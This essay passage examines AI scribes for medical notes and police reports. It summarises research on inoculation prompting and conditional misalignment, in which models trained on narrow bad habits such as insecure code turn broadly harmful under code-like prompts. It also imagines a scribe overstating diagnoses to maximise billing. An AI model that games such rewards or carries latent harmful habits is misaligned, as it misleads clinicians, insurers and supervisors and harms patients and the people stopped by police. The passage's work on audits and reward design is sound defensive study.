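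A few checked records could make inoculation work better. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments in which most examples combined a wanted habit with an unwanted one. The researchers left the inoculating instruction off a clean 5 percent of examples and repeated those until they filled 25 percent of training. The unwanted habit appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation, and the model kept more of the wanted one. With 10,000 records, this method would mean checking 500 and showing each five times.

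Reviewers have to be strict about which records they label clean. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put flawed examples into the clean group, the unwanted habit came back, but putting clean examples into the flawed group did little harm. They introduced these errors at random, whereas reviewers of medical notes might all make the same mistake.

The most serious objection comes from *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data seemed to fix the problem in GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, a model whose training data was only 20 percent insecure code gave harmful answers 22.3 percent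 of the time.

Inoculated models had the same weakness. In one experiment, the training instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. A later instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the unwanted character back in many answers, although the results varied widely between copies of the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behavior to an invented word, but other prompts could still bring it out.

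Clinics' ordinary prompts may resemble the inoculating instruction. A model trained with "use the diagnosis that pays most" could choose accurate diagnoses in a neutral test but overstate them when a clinic asks it to "document the visit so that it supports the bill." Even "do not overstate the diagnosis" might trigger the same behavior. A developer would need to test the model with the prompts that clinics use.

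Suppressing a habit also does not teach a model what to write instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models mostly stopped endorsing users' false claims but rarely corrected them. Similarly, a model could stop writing "furtive movement" and still not describe what the man did with his hand. None of the inoculation experiments described here used clinical notes or police reports.

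### Observations first, conclusions second

Changing the format of a record does not require retraining the model. The software can list what people saw, heard or measured, with a source for each item, and leave the diagnosis or legal reason for a separate line. Suppose a man with pneumonia has one low oxygen reading. A scribe might draft this invented note:

> Pneumonia with acute hypoxic respiratory failure. Monitor closely.

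With the observations first, the finished note could read:

> Observations: Oxygen saturation was 89 percent at 9:10 and 94 percent at 10:05, both on room air (monitor). The breathing rate was 18 (nursing chart, 9:12). The patient spoke in full sentences (recording, 3:40 to 4:15). No oxygen was given (treatment record). Physician's diagnosis: Pneumonia, with one low oxygen reading that improved without treatment.

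The second version includes the normal breathing rate and the better reading, which the first left out. A physician could still diagnose respiratory failure, but a reviewer would see at once which findings supported it and which did not.

An invented police report could change in the same way. The original might be:

> In a high-crime area, I observed the male blade his body and make a furtive movement toward his waistband. I stopped and frisked him.

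The rewritten version describes the movements and separates them from the officer's interpretation:

> Observations: The man looked at our car and turned his right side toward the wall (video, 21:14:08). He put his right hand in his jacket pocket. I saw this from the driver's seat, but my camera did not capture it. I saw no bulge or object. We had no call or complaint about him. Reason for the stop and frisk: I thought he might be hiding a gun because he turned away and put his hand in his pocket.

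A supervisor who reads the new report may conclude that the officer had too little reason for the stop, which was hard to see in the original. The new report also keeps an observation that the camera missed and labels it as the officer's own account.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this format reduces unsupported terms, but some evidence suggests that drafts need closer checking than they get. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University that used three kinds of AI to produce police reports. In one assault case, the input said only that the victim had not gone to a medical facility, but the report said the victim had refused to go. A rule requiring a source for "refused" might have exposed the error.

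The Carnegie Mellon researchers also asked experienced officers to correct reports containing planted mistakes. The officers missed many of the mistakes, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better at work. Links to the recording would make checking easier only for officers who opened them.

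The Federation also wants departments to decide whether officers may read an AI draft before writing their own observations, since the draft could affect what they remember. Writing first would protect the officer's account but would use some of the time the software is supposed to save.

### Drafts, rewards and audits

A hospital or police department should keep the first draft, as California's law on police reports requires, along with any notes the writer gave the software. The developer needs to change the model or its instructions if an unsupported term keeps appearing in first drafts, but retraining the model will not help if people keep adding the term afterward.

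Developers should also avoid rewarding a model because an insurer pays or a supervisor approves. They could instead give it 1 point for using T when independent evidence shows F, take away *c* points for using T without F, and give 0 for leaving T out. If the chance of F is *p*, using T earns an average of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model gains by using T only when F is more than 75 percent likely. A reward for paid claims has no such cutoff if insurers pay for T whether or not F is present.

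The penalty has to be set carefully, because a very high one would teach the model to omit a diagnosis whenever there was any doubt. This kind of reward also requires independent evidence for every scored example, which costs far more to collect than payment records.

Regular audits could supply some of that evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police in Boulder, Colorado, tried comparing AI-generated reports with video each month. The Federation also suggests planting errors like the ones AI makes and checking whether officers correct them. A planted phrase such as "reached toward his waistband" would be a better test than the absurd sentences that Axon's Draft One inserts. Before a report became official, the department would have to remove any planted error the officer had missed.

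Small agencies may struggle to do this because many would need years to collect the several hundred events that a reliable comparison can require. About three-quarters of the more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States have fewer than 25 officers. The Federation proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, test products and share the results. That would help agencies choose software, but it would not show how their own officers use it.

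### Substitutes, missing terms and words spoken for the recording

Banning a phrase is the easiest correction to get around. Suppose a model gives "furtive movement" a probability of 40 percent, "blading" 15 percent and plain descriptions the other 45 percent. If the software blocks "furtive movement" and rescales the rest, "blading" rises to 25 percent. Police officers have already adopted new stock phrases without using a model.

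Requiring observations makes substitution harder because the rule applies to any wording. Substitution is still possible, since an observation can become a stock phrase too. New York's "rectangular bulge" sounds like a plain description and could be entered unchanged on a form that asks for observations first. Auditors therefore need to check whether there was a bulge, regardless of the report's wording.

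Leaving out a required term can also do harm. Suppose a cautious scribe records that a woman has an oxygen saturation of 86 percent, is taking 32 breaths a minute and needs oxygen, and the physician adds no diagnosis. The coder cannot supply "acute respiratory failure," so the hospital may lose a payment it has earned, and an insurer might refuse to cover care that the diagnosis would have justified. In a police report, an officer who writes only that a man "turned to his right" may leave out the reason for a lawful stop, such as a caller's report of a man with a gun at that corner.

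The separate conclusion line is meant to prevent this, and the software can remind the writer to fill it in. But a reminder can also prompt someone to look for a better-paying diagnosis or a stronger reason for a stop, so it should appear only after the writer has recorded the observations, and be phrased as an open question that doesn't suggest a term. Later additions should have their own date and source.

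Links to a transcript are least useful when someone said the term so that it would be recorded. If an officer says "he's blading" during a stop, meaning that the man is turning his body to hide something, the software can link the word in the report to the exact second of audio. The link shows that the officer said it, but not that the man was hiding anything. The same problem arises when a doctor says "acute respiratory failure" aloud for the scribe.

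Software should include such statements, because doctors often record examination findings by saying them aloud. It should label the words as the speaker's own account and look for a separate source, such as an oxygen reading or a video frame. It should also note when the words were spoken, so that a reader can tell whether an officer mentioned a bulge before or after the frisk. If the video is too dark to show the man's jacket, the software should note in the report that nothing else confirms the bulge.
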